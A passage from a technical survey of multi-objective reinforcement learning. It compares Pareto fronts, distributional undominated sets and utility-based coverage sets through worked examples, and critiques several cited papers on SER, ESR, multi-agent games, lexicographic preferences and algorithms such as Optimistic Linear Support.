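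The right criterion may depend on something outside the task. Hayes describes a power station that burns fossil fuel and runs its policy once a day. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the right criterion if the government limits the station's carbon dioxide emissions per year, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) is right if it limits them per day. The Pareto front is the same in both cases, but it is a safe default only under the annual limit.

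### Where the chance comes from

Forbidding mixtures solves the problem in the mining example, where Z is on the front of deterministic policies, and in any finite problem whose environment involves no chance. Under ESR, the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its base policies, so a mixture never beats the best of them. (Under SER it can, as in a two-step example in *AETDICE* (2026), where the best policy picks two of three actions with probability one half each.) Without chance in the environment, even an agent that randomises at every step is in effect picking one fixed sequence of actions at random, so under ESR it would do at least as well by always following the best sequence. Each fixed sequence has a single outcome, so SER and ESR agree about it. With mixtures forbidden, the front of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones, therefore contains an optimal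 policy for every increasing utility function under either criterion.

Banning stochastic policies doesn't help when the environment itself involves chance, as most do. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable. Treatment A is equally likely to be fully effective with no comfort, (1, 0), or comfortable with no effect, (0, 1). Treatment B yields (0.45, 0.45) for certain. Because the patient wants a balance, the utility is the product of the two numbers. A's average of (0.5, 0.5) dominates B, but A's utility is 0 under either result, while B's is 0.2025. Choosing A is already a deterministic policy, and the chance lies in how the patient's body responds, so no restriction on the agent's policies would put B back on the front.

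### Comparing whole distributions

Röpke and colleagues propose to compare the full distributions of returns instead of their averages. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, a standard tool in economics. For a single objective, one gamble dominates another in this sense if, for every level, its probability of ending up at or below that level is no higher. With several objectives, let $F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that the return of policy $\pi$ is at most $v_i$ on every objective $i$ at once. Then $\pi$ first-order stochastically dominates $\pi'$ if

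$$F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) \le F_{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v}.$$

In the mining example, neither Z nor the coin toss dominates the other, so both stay in the set. Z doesn't dominate the coin toss because Z always yields at most (4, 4), while the coin toss never does, since one of its two amounts is always 10 tonnes. The coin toss doesn't dominate Z because it yields at most (10, 0) half the time and Z never does. Z does dominate W, because any limits that cover (4, 4) also cover (3, 3).

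This condition alone doesn't guarantee that anyone strictly prefers the dominating policy. In one of the paper's examples, the first policy yields (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3. The second yields (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4) with equal probability. The first policy has a lower $F$ at (2, 2) and never a higher one. But each objective taken separately has the same distribution under both policies, so a user who adds the objectives gets 6 on average from both. Röpke and colleagues therefore define distributional dominance, which also requires strict dominance on at least one objective taken by itself.

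The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. Distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance, because a policy with less probability at or below every level also has a higher mean. The DUS therefore includes the whole Pareto front. It also includes policies like Z and treatment B, which have inferior averages but are not distributionally dominated. The ESR set, proposed earlier by Hayes and others, also uses stochastic dominance, but according to Röpke and colleagues it implicitly assumes that the returns on different objectives are independent, which is false for a coin toss that brings one mineral or the other.

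Some policies in the DUS are never anyone's best choice under ESR, for the same reason that mixtures are never needed there. If a mixture of two policies distributionally dominates a third, each user covered by the paper's theorem prefers at least one of the two to the third. The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) leaves out such policies. In general, neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS contains the other. Suppose two policies yield (1, 5) and (5, 1) for certain, and a third yields (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. The third averages (2, 2), so it is on the front of these three policies, but it is not in the CDUS because an even mixture of the first two distributionally dominates it. Conversely, suppose one policy yields (1, 5) or (3, 3) with equal probability and another yields (2, 5) for certain. The first averages (2, 4), so the second Pareto-dominates it, but the first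 is still in the CDUS because it gives an even chance of 3 on the first objective, which some users may badly need.

### Who the distributional set still leaves out

The guarantee that comes with these sets is narrower than it may seem. Röpke and colleagues prove it for two objectives and for increasing utility functions with

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial v_1\, \partial v_2} \le 0,$$

which means that having more of one good never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. They call such users multivariate risk-averse. The owner with regular customers, whose utility is $\sqrt{v_1} + \sqrt{v_2}$, meets the condition. The alloy maker doesn't, because an extra tonne of one mineral is useful only if there is enough of the other. Nor does the patient, since the mixed derivative of $v_1 \cdot v_2$ is 1. So the very users who show that the front is not enough fall outside the theorem about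 its replacement.

The DUS can leave out the option a user should choose. Suppose the alloy maker can choose between two new sites. The first yields (11, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and the second yields (0, 0) or (10, 10) with equal probability. The first distributionally dominates the second, so the second is not in the DUS. But the alloy maker's average utility is 0.105 at the first site and 5.1 at the second. A multivariate risk-averse user would avoid the second site because it may yield nothing. The alloy maker should accept that risk because the first site never yields both minerals together.

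Röpke and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, which shows that first-order stochastic dominance can rank policies in the wrong order for a smooth version of the product utility. That utility is about 8.55 for the dominating policy and 9.74 for the dominated one. This happens because $F$ only records how likely a policy is to do badly on every objective at once. A test that is right for every increasing utility function must also compare how likely policies are to do well on every objective at once and, more generally, the probabilities of all regions that a user can't leave by getting more. In the example above, the second site has an even chance of yielding at least 10 tonnes of each mineral, while the first has no chance. Such a strict test would rule out fewer policies, so the resulting set would be even larger.

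Even so, a user can do much better with a policy from the DUS than with any policy on the front. In a case study of one problem, Röpke and colleagues considered two users, one whose utility was the product of the objectives and one whose utility was the smaller of them. The best policy on the front gave the first user an expected utility of 34.87 and the second 5.37. A single policy in the DUS gave them 49.59 and 6.49, which is 42 and 21 per cent more, although its average return was Pareto-dominated. The case study doesn't show that the DUS held the best policy for either user, because neither utility function satisfies the theorem.

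### How large the sets get

The drawback of comparing distributions is that it produces a much larger set. Röpke and colleagues randomly generated five two-objective problems in each of three sizes and used an algorithm to learn the DUS of each problem. They then computed what share of the DUS belonged to each smaller set. The last column is for the convex hull, which contains the policies that are optimal for linear utility.

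| Problem | Policies in the DUS | CDUS | Pareto front | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

In the largest problems, multiplying the averages gives about 22 policies on the front and about 340 in the CDUS. A person could look through 22 policies in an afternoon, but hardly 340. Learning the set for one of these 15-state problems also took an average of 17 hours on a single processor core.

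The counts may be inexact because the algorithm rounded the distributions to three decimals and merged similar ones whenever an intermediate set grew too large. The proportions may also differ in practice, since random problems probably have less structure than real ones, as Röpke and colleagues point out. The front was always part of the CDUS in these experiments, but it need not be in general.

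Röpke recommends "learn large, prune later", which means learning a comprehensive set of policies first and shrinking it once something is known about the user. This is sensible if one set has to serve many kinds of user. If there is only one user, it takes less work to ask beforehand whether they care about single runs. A user who cares only about averages needs at most the Pareto front, which excludes about 97 per cent of the policies in the largest problems.

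### Between one run and many

SER and ESR are the two ends of a scale. If a user's utility depends on the average outcome of $n$ independent runs, the policy's score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{G}_1 + \cdots + \mathbf{G}_n}{n}\right)\right]$$

With $n = 1$ this is ESR, and as $n$ grows it approaches SER. For the alloy maker, Z is worth 4.08 for every $n$. Tossing a coin between X and Y before each run is worth 0.1 for one run, 2.6 for three and about 3.9 for ten. It first overtakes Z at sixteen runs, where it is worth about 4.1. So even in a problem this simple, "many runs" can mean more than a dozen. An agent that remembers its last choice can do better by alternating between X and Y, which gives (5, 5) for certain after two runs and is worth 5.1, but this amounts to treating the two runs as one longer run.

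*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic case of this kind from toxicology. In its example, a company plans the work of three employees who handle toxic substances, and each run lasts a month. Chronic exposure over many months calls for SER, and the total dose in one month calls for ESR. Toxicologists also speak of sub-chronic exposure, which lasts up to about 90 days, or roughly three runs, so Mertens and colleagues place it between ESR and SER. They suggest looking at the distribution of the dose summed over three runs, but left this out of their experiments for simplicity.

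The DUS also covers these users, as long as they meet the conditions of its theorem. If one policy distributionally dominates another in a single run, its total over several independent runs also dominates the other's total. This follows from replacing the worse policy's runs one at a time, since each replacement preserves the dominance. Mertens and colleagues write that the DUS in theory contains all optimal policies under both SER and ESR, but for ESR this is true only with the restriction on utility functions.

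A high dose can also do harm within a day, but the return of a run doesn't show this. Thirteen units a day for 30 days and 390 units on one day with nothing on the others give the same monthly total, so the front, the DUS and the CDUS don't distinguish between them. Making the daily harm a separate objective solves this.

Mertens and colleagues trained a schedule on each criterion to show that the timescale matters. The ESR schedule rotated the employees and kept all three near the monthly threshold of 400 units. The SER schedule protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the least skilled. The schedule for daily harm mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skill. A fourth schedule, trained on all three timescales together, exposed the least skilled employee even more than the SER schedule did.

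The difference between the ESR and SER schedules probably doesn't come from the criteria. An employee's dose before noise is the toxicity of the task multiplied by 0.25, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on skill, and the three tasks have a total toxicity of 105 a day. If nobody receives more than $d$ units a day, then $d/0.25 + d/0.4 + d/0.8$ must be at least 105, so $d$ is at least 13.5, or about 406 units a month. No schedule can therefore keep all three employees below the threshold of 400. The utility function gives each employee a score between 0 and 1 that equals one half at 400 units, so a balanced schedule that keeps everyone near 400 scores about 1.5 out of 3. Leaving the least skilled employee on the most toxic task every day scores about 1.9, even for a single month, so the balanced schedule isn't the best one under ESR either. The schedules probably differed because Mertens and colleagues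 used a different learning algorithm for each criterion. Their argument about daily harm doesn't depend on this result.

### Several agents with different users

So far one agent has acted for one user. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, asked what happens when two agents act for users with different utility functions. They invented a small game called Game20, in which two players each choose L or R and both receive the same vector of payoffs on two objectives:

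| | Column player chooses L | Column player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses L | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Row player chooses R | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

The players receive the same payoffs, but each has a personal weight $w$ that sets how much the two objectives matter to them. In one version of the analysis, both players have linear utility, $w v_1 + (1-w) v_2$. In the other, both have Cobb-Douglas utility, $v_1^{w} v_2^{1-w}$, a standard form in economics that favours balanced outcomes. Players may randomise, and they apply their utility functions to average payoffs, as under SER.

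The usual solution in such games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Mannion and Rădulescu let each player's probability of choosing L range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 joint strategies. They varied the players' weights in the same way, which gives 10,201 pairs of players. For every pair, they looked for equilibria and checked which were on the Pareto front of all joint strategies. With linear utility, every pair had at least one equilibrium on the front, but with Cobb-Douglas utility, some pairs had equilibria and none of them were on the front.

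A grid can miss an equilibrium that lies between its points. For ten values of the row player's weight, a step of 0.01 was too coarse to find the equilibria, so Mannion and Rădulescu had to use 0.005. With steps as small as 0.001, they still found pairs without an equilibrium on the front. They left a mathematical proof for later.

Game20 can be solved exactly for one pair of utility functions. Let the row player have Cobb-Douglas weights of 0.05 and 0.95 on the two objectives, and the column player 0.56 and 0.44. Whatever the row player does, the column player's best reply is to choose L at most 90 per cent of the time, and against any such reply the row player does best to choose R every time. The column player's best reply to R is to choose L 40 per cent of the time, so this is the only equilibrium, with an average payoff of (1.4, 2.2). If the row player instead chose L 9 per cent of the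 time and the column player 37 per cent, they would average about (1.403, 2.203), which is higher on both objectives. The equilibrium is therefore off the Pareto front, and this is not an artefact of the grid.

The linear result is also exact for this game. The row player prefers to match the column player's choice, since (3, 1) dominates (2, 1) when the column player chooses L, and (1, 3) dominates (1, 2) when the column player chooses R. The column player has no reason to switch from both choosing L if their weight on the first objective is at least 1/3, or from both choosing R if it is at most 2/3. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is always an equilibrium outcome, and both are on the front.

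### Is a stable outcome a better one?

Mannion and Rădulescu take their result as evidence for the utility-based approach, because someone who searches only the front may be unable to find an equilibrium. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the front leaves out anything the players would want. Both players receive the same payoffs and have increasing utility functions, so an outcome with more of both objectives is better for both of them. Whenever an equilibrium is off the front, some joint strategy on the front is at least as good for each player, and strictly better if both care about both objectives. In the example, the front has no stable outcome for this pair. Both players prefer (1.403, 2.203) to the equilibrium, but it isn't stable because the row player would gain by switching to R every time.

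The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure when written as a game with shared payoffs on two objectives. If both players cooperate, they get (3, 3), and if both defect, they get (1, 1). If only the row player defects, they get (4, 0), and if only the column player defects, they get (0, 4). Suppose the row player puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective and the column player puts 0.9 on the second. Each then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1), which (3, 3) dominates. Few people would recommend (1, 1) just because it is stable. Both utility functions here are linear, so the contrast between linear and Cobb-Douglas utility in Game20 is not a general rule.

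Learning agents can miss the front even when it contains an equilibrium. Mannion and Rădulescu also trained pairs of agents on Game20, 100 times for each setting, with each agent learning independently to maximise its own utility. In one setting, the row player cared only about the first objective and the column player only about the second. The column player should then always choose R, which gives the row player 1 whichever action it takes. Both choosing R is an equilibrium with a payoff of (1, 3), and it is on the front. None of the runs reached it, and 34 ended at (1, 2), where the column player gets a third less and the row player gets the same. This is probably because the row player gains from choosing L while the column player still sometimes chooses L, and later has no reason to switch to R.

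Stability matters if nobody can enforce an agreement. A city that controls all its traffic signals can pick a joint policy from the front and install it, but two companies whose delivery robots share a street may each reprogram their own robot the next day, so they need to know which policies they would end up with. Even then, equilibria can't simply replace the front as the solution set. Earlier work that Mannion and Rădulescu cite shows that a game with several objectives may have no equilibrium under SER, which would leave the set empty.

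Game20 provides limited evidence because it is one game with two players, two actions, two objectives and shared payoffs. If each player received a different payoff vector, an outcome could be better for one and worse for the other, and researchers would first have to decide whose objectives the front should include. The front can still be used to measure how much the players lose by not having an agreement. In the Cobb-Douglas example, they could gain only about 0.003 on each objective, which is hardly enough to justify a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could gain 2 on each, raising their payoff from 1 to 3.

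## What if a person's preferences do not fit a utility function?

The derivations so far assume that the user has a utility function and that some policy maximises it. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) treats these as two separate assumptions, that one can optimise any utility function and that one can write any preference as a utility function. An earlier paper on the same questions, *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez), states that "none of the assumptions is correct". The 2026 paper says only that they do not always hold, which is fairer, since both hold for many ordinary users.

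### When no policy is best

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and may randomise. If it takes the first action with probability $p$, its value vector is $(p, 1-p)$. Rodriguez-Soto gives it a user with this utility function:

$$u(x, y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{x}{2} + y + 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ \tfrac{x}{2} + y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user mostly wants the second objective but gets a bonus if the agent doesn't neglect the first one completely. The utility function is increasing. Under SER, every policy with $p$ above 0 has a utility of $2 - p/2$, which rises as $p$ gets closer to 0, but at $p = 0$ the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1. No policy is therefore best, so a class that contains this function has no coverage set in the strict sense.

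The earlier paper used the function $1/|x-y|$ for the same purpose. That was a weaker example because the function isn't increasing in general: (3, 1) dominates (2, 1) but has half the utility. It counts as increasing only on the line of achievable vectors, where no vector dominates another.

The practical loss is small, since the user gets 1.99 with $p = 0.02$ and the agent can get arbitrarily close to 2. The Pareto front has the same problem, since it contains all these policies and none of them is best. But the argument from dominance still works, because for every policy off the front, the front contains a better one.

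The jump at $x = 0$ causes the trouble. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if the utility function is continuous, a best policy from any one starting state exists under SER in every finite problem. The achievable value vectors form a polytope that includes its boundary, and a continuous function on such a set always reaches its maximum. The best policy can be stationary, though it may have to randomise. The mining owner with regular customers and the alloy maker both have continuous utility functions. If the agent has only finitely many value vectors to choose from, a best one exists whatever the function.

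Jumps in the utility function cause the same problem under ESR. In another of the paper's examples, the agent chooses at every step, without end, between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The user's utility is the sum of the two returns if both are positive, and a small negative number otherwise. An agent that takes the first action exactly once gets a utility of about 112 if it does so on the first step, 1,011 on the second and 1,101 on the third. Each further step of waiting raises the utility, but an agent that waits for ever gets the negative number.

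For continuous functions under ESR, Rodriguez-Soto concludes that a best policy exists and can be stationary. This conclusion relies on an unproven assumption that stationary policies can produce every return that other policies can, and is too strong even where the assumption holds. Suppose the agent chooses for ever between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the discount factor is 0.5, and utility is the smaller of the two returns. The returns add up to 2, so the utility can't exceed 1. The agent gets 1 by taking the first action once and the second from then on. A stationary policy that never randomises gets 0, and one that randomises almost never splits the returns evenly, so it averages less than 1.

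A best policy exists here and for other continuous functions, but the agent may need to remember its history. Because of discounting, two policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same score, so the argument about closed sets applies to the policies themselves.

### Best from the start but not from the middle

Rodriguez-Soto also asks for more: a single policy that is best from every state. His example uses the Tchebycheff function (he spells it Chebyshev), which scores a value vector by its worst weighted distance from a reference point. In the first state, the agent has only one action, which yields (1, 0) and leads to a second state. There it chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), and the run ends. Nothing is discounted. The reference point is (3.5, 20) and the weights are 1 and 1/19, so the score is

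$$\psi(x, y) = -\max\left(|3.5 - x|,\ \tfrac{1}{19}\,|20 - y|\right).$$

| Choice in the second state | Value from the first state | Score | Value from the second state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

The agent should plan to choose (2, 20) from the first state, but (3, 1) scores higher from the second, so no deterministic policy is best from both. No randomised policy is best from both either, because the best probability of choosing (2, 20) is 0.75 from the first state and 0.25 from the second.

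The example has a small flaw, because a value of 4 on the first objective exceeds the reference point and the function penalises the excess. Moving the reference point to (4, 20) and lowering the first weight to 0.75 fixes this without removing the reversal.

A smoother function doesn't prevent the reversal either. In the same problem, $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$ is smooth and increasing for positive values, but the preference still reverses, this time in the other direction. From the first state, (3, 1) scores 4.17 and (2, 20) scores 4.16. From the second, (2, 20) scores higher, with 3.24 to 3.21.

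Under SER, it helps if the utility function is an increasing function of a weighted sum. It then ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does, so some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state. Under ESR, this condition is not enough, as Rodriguez-Soto shows with a single-objective example. The agent first earns 10 and then chooses between a sure 19 and a gamble that pays 30 or 10 with equal probability. For one increasing utility function, the gamble has the higher expected utility from the start (300 against 290), but the sure reward has the higher expected utility from the second state (181 against 155).

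| Criterion | Enough for a best policy from a given start | Enough for one policy that is best from every state |
|---|---|---|
| SER | Continuous utility | An increasing function of a weighted sum |
| ESR | Continuous utility, if the agent may use its history | A weighted sum, possibly plus a constant |

Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is best when evaluated from the starting states but later takes actions that look suboptimal. He wants algorithms to test for this, since methods that evaluate policies only from the starting states can't detect it.

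For most users, though, the contradiction is only apparent. When the agent in the Tchebycheff example reaches the second state, it already has 1 unit of the first objective, and scoring the second state from scratch ignores that unit. A user who cares about the total for the run is still choosing between totals of (3, 20) and (4, 1), and should still prefer the option that adds (2, 20). Likewise, someone who already has 10 can reasonably take a gamble that someone with nothing would refuse. These users need a policy that is best when judged from the start of the run, and an agent that keeps following it.

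The stricter requirement matters when runs can begin in the second state, or when the user has already spent what the agent earned. Roijers and colleagues point out that whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can depend on where runs begin, so a researcher has to specify the starting conditions accurately in any case.

### Safety first, then speed

The second assumption fails for some preferences that are easy to describe. Under a lexicographic preference, the user ranks the objectives and compares policies on the most important one first. The next objective only breaks ties. Take a passenger who puts safety before speed and a self-driving car with three driving styles, where the first number is a safety score and the second is the average speed:

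- slow: (10, 30)
- normal: (10, 50)
- fast: (8, 60)

The passenger prefers normal to slow and slow to fast. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and numbering the options this way works for any finite list. It stops working when the car can pick a style at random, because the possible average values then fill the triangle between the three vectors and the list is no longer finite.

At any safety level between 8 and 10, the triangle contains a slowest and a fastest option. The passenger prefers the fastest, so a utility function would have to give it a higher number, leaving a gap between the two utilities. The passenger also prefers any safer option, so the gap at a higher safety level must lie entirely above the gap at a lower one. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each contains a rational number that no other gap contains. But there are uncountably many safety levels between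 8 and 10 and only countably many rational numbers, so no such utility function exists, continuous or not. Rodriguez-Soto credits the result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

With a weight of 20 on safety and 1 on speed, a weighted sum gives normal a score of 250, slow 230 and fast 220, which is the right order. But a car that drives fast one time in ten and normally otherwise averages (9.8, 51) and scores 247, so it ranks above the slow car although it is less safe. A larger weight on safety corrects this mistake, but the same mistake then occurs with a car that drives fast one time in a hundred, or in a thousand.

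Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward function can reproduce a user's ranking of all policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out lexicographic rankings, apart from degenerate cases. It also rules out ranking policies by their worst objective, even though the minimum is a utility function for that ranking. Rodriguez-Soto cites the result as proof that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order, but as stated it covers only rewards. The argument about gaps is what rules out every such utility function.

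Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto sets a weaker condition, calling a utility function quasi-representative at a state if the policies that maximise it from that state are exactly the ones the user most prefers. The weighted sum above is quasi-representative for the passenger because it puts normal driving first, even though it ranks some of the other policies wrongly.

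For a lexicographic user in a finite problem, a large enough weight on the most important objective always does this. With more than two objectives, each needs a large enough weight relative to the next. Such weights exist because the polytope of value vectors has finitely many corners, so the weights have to give the right result in only finitely many comparisons. The convex coverage set therefore contains a best policy for this user. But how large the weight must be depends on the problem. For the three driving styles, any weight above 5 is enough. If fast driving had a safety score of 9.9, the weight would have to be above 100.

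Rodriguez-Soto also shows that, in general, a quasi-representative function exists if the preference is complete (the user can compare any two options), transitive, and has a most preferred policy from every state. Under SER, he constructs one by listing the most preferred value vector of each state, numbering these vectors from worst to best, and giving every other vector a utility of 0. The construction is a valid proof but is of little use for training, because writing the function down requires already knowing the best policies, and all the policies with a utility of 0 look equally bad to a learning agent.

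His claim that the same holds under ESR is wrong. The proof assigns an expected utility to each distribution of returns separately, but a utility function on returns already fixes the expected utility of every distribution over them. Suppose a mining owner, who cares about long-run averages, prefers a fair coin toss between X and Y to anything else. Under ESR, the coin toss's score is the average of the scores of X and Y, whatever the utility function. If that score is the highest, X and Y must both have it too, so the function cannot rank the coin toss above them.

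It is doubtful that many people have lexicographic preferences. The passenger above would give up any amount of speed for the smallest gain in safety, and so might prefer that the car not drive at all. Most people who say "safety first" probably mean that the car should be safe enough and then as fast as possible. A utility function can represent this preference. Below the safety threshold, utility equals the safety score, and above it, utility equals the threshold plus a positive amount that grows with speed. The function jumps at the threshold, and Skalse and Abate show that in general no single reward can reproduce its ranking either, but it still represents the preference.

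### Who can use the front without a utility function?

The Pareto front contains a lexicographic user's favourite policy, whichever objective comes first. A policy that dominated the favourite would be at least as good on every objective and better on the most important objective where the two differ. The user would prefer that policy, so no policy can dominate their favourite.

This argument works only if a favourite policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto infers that one does because a lexicographic order can compare any two policies. That isn't sufficient, since we can compare any two whole numbers and there is no largest one. In a finite problem a favourite does exist because, as before, the set of achievable vectors includes its boundary. Some policies therefore reach the highest safety score, and some of those reach the highest speed possible at that score.

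The Pareto front also works for people who can't compare every pair of options. Suppose a mining owner can't say whether site X, with 10 tonnes of the first mineral, is better or worse than site Y, with 10 tonnes of the second. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent owner would prefer X if it had another 100 kilos, while this owner might still be unable to compare them. No single utility function can describe this owner, because it would assign each site a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

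The front only requires such an owner to prefer an option to any other that it dominates. If the owner prefers no available policy to the chosen one, then no available policy dominates it, so it is on the front. The owner doesn't need to rank X against Y but, as with the earlier guarantees for the front, does have to judge policies by their average outcomes.

A utility-based researcher could describe this owner with a set of utility functions, where the owner prefers one site to another only when every function in the set agrees. But the usual derivation can then drop too much. Suppose the set contains all weighted sums, the agent must commit to one site, and $w$ is the weight on the first mineral. The convex coverage set is then X and Y, which leaves out Z. But X is worth less than Z when $w$ is below 0.4, and Y is worth less than Z when $w$ is above 0.6, so the owner prefers neither to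 Z.

Whether dropping Z does any harm depends on why the weights vary. If they are market prices that the owner will know tomorrow, X or Y will then be better than Z, so dropping Z does no harm. But if the owner never settles on a trade-off between the minerals, Z is as reasonable a choice as X or Y, and only the Pareto front still includes it.

### Why some utility functions have to be ruled out

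If the utility-based approach allowed any utility function at all, in an attempt to accommodate everyone, a coverage set could leave out only policies with duplicate value vectors. This is because every value vector has a function that gives it a utility of 1 and gives all others 0. For example, site W yields 3 tonnes of each mineral and site Z yields 4, but W is the only good choice for a user who assigns 1 to (3, 3) and 0 to everything else. A constant utility function, which describes a user who doesn't care about minerals, would not by itself cause this problem. It would put every policy in the undominated set, but a coverage set could still be small.

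Roijers and colleagues note in a footnote that without some assumption about utility, such as that it is increasing, one can't discard any policies, and computing the value of all of them is probably intractable.

Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but it doesn't let the researcher discard any policies. A user whose utility is the negative distance from (3, 3) has a continuous utility function and still likes W best. Discarding policies requires the assumption that more is better. With both assumptions, the answer is still a Pareto coverage set, because the Tchebycheff functions that show why each part of the front is necessary are continuous and increasing.

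The utility-based approach therefore needs an assumption about what people want. The most general useful one is that their preferences respect dominance, which the axiomatic approach also assumes. The utility-based approach adds that each person's preferences form a complete ranking with numbers attached. This helps when the researcher knows something about the numbers, because that knowledge can make the set smaller. Otherwise, the added assumption only excludes people like the owner who can't compare X and Y.

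### Can the utility function stay in the user's head?

Roijers and colleagues can respond to much of this, because their approach starts from the premise that the utility function can stay "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking.

The reply covers users who can't state their preferences, such as the planners with the beautiful view, because their choice between actual plans shows which one they value more. It also covers the lexicographic passenger when the list of options is finite, because some utility function fits any ranking of a finite list. More generally, whatever a person picks from a list, some utility function puts that option first.

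But if every choice fits some utility function, then saying that the user has one doesn't tell the researcher which policies to leave off the list. To leave any off, the researcher must assume, before the user chooses, that the function belongs to a particular class, such as weighted sums. If the researcher has already removed Z, an owner who would have picked it can't reveal that preference.

Group preferences are even harder to fit to a utility function. Roijers and colleagues mention committees whose members have different preferences and agendas. Suppose three members rank the mining sites, best first, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the committee prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No utility function, hidden or not, fits these votes, because it would have to score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Once the committee picks a site, one can invent a function that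 ranks it first, but that function won't explain the votes or predict the committee's next choice.

The researcher can safely leave out W even for this committee, since all three members want more of both minerals and would vote for Z over W. The members can then choose from X, Y and Z on the front, but the front doesn't provide a way to break the cycle.

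## Which algorithms does each approach lead to?

The definition of a solution determines much of the algorithm. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of weights on the objectives, so an algorithm can find the set by trying different weights. Some policies on the Pareto front aren't best for any weights, so finding the whole front requires a different search method. A user with a known but nonlinear utility function needs only one policy, but the update rule used in much of reinforcement learning doesn't give the right answer in this case.

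### Trying weights

Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) finds a convex coverage set by solving a series of ordinary single-objective problems. As Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, describe it, the method repeatedly selects weights and calls a single-objective learner to find the best policy for them. Suppose the mining agent must commit to one site, and let $w$ be the weight on the first mineral. OLS then takes these steps:

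1. Solve the problem at the two extreme weights. At $w = 1$ the best site is X, and at $w = 0$ it is Y. Each is worth 10.
2. Find the weight at which the two sites are worth the same. X is worth $10w$ and Y is worth $10(1-w)$, so they cross at $w = 0.5$, where both are worth 5.
3. Solve the problem at $w = 0.5$. Z is worth 4 and W is worth 3, so nothing beats X and Y.
4. Stop, because no crossing is left to test, and return X and Y.

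Testing one weight between the extremes is enough because every policy's utility is a straight line in $w$. The three solutions show that no policy's utility exceeds 10 at either extreme or 5 at $w = 0.5$. A straight line within those limits can't rise above Y's line to the left of 0.5 or above X's line to the right.

OLS is called "optimistic" because, when there are several crossings, it first tests the one with the largest possible improvement. Step 1 shows that no policy can be worth more than 10 at $w = 0.5$, where X and Y are worth 5, so a new policy could add at most 5 there. A researcher who stops early therefore knows how much a user could be losing.

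If another site yielded (7, 7), step 3 would find it, and OLS would then test two new crossings, at $w = 0.3$ and $w = 0.7$. It would find nothing better at either and stop after solving for five weights instead of three.

OLS never returns Z, because Z isn't the best site at any weight. This is harmless for an owner who sells at market prices, but not for the owner with regular customers if the agent can't randomise. OLS can miss a large share of the Pareto front in this way. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a small benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Ten deterministic policies are on the Pareto front, and six of them aren't best for any weights.

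### One network for every weight

Each solution in OLS may require training a new agent. A weight-conditioned network avoids this by taking the weight vector as an input alongside the state. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$ of future returns, and the agent takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}$. The agent trains on randomly drawn weights and records the full reward vector at each step, so it can reuse the same experience for other weights. After training, the agent can immediately act on the weights a user supplies.

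A more recent variant gives each weight vector its own network. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single policy network has trouble serving conflicting weights. Their method, PSL-MORL, trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and produces a policy network $\phi(\mathbf{w})$. Because hypernetworks are unstable to train, the method blends this output with a set of parameters $\theta_1$ that all weights share:

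$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{w})$$

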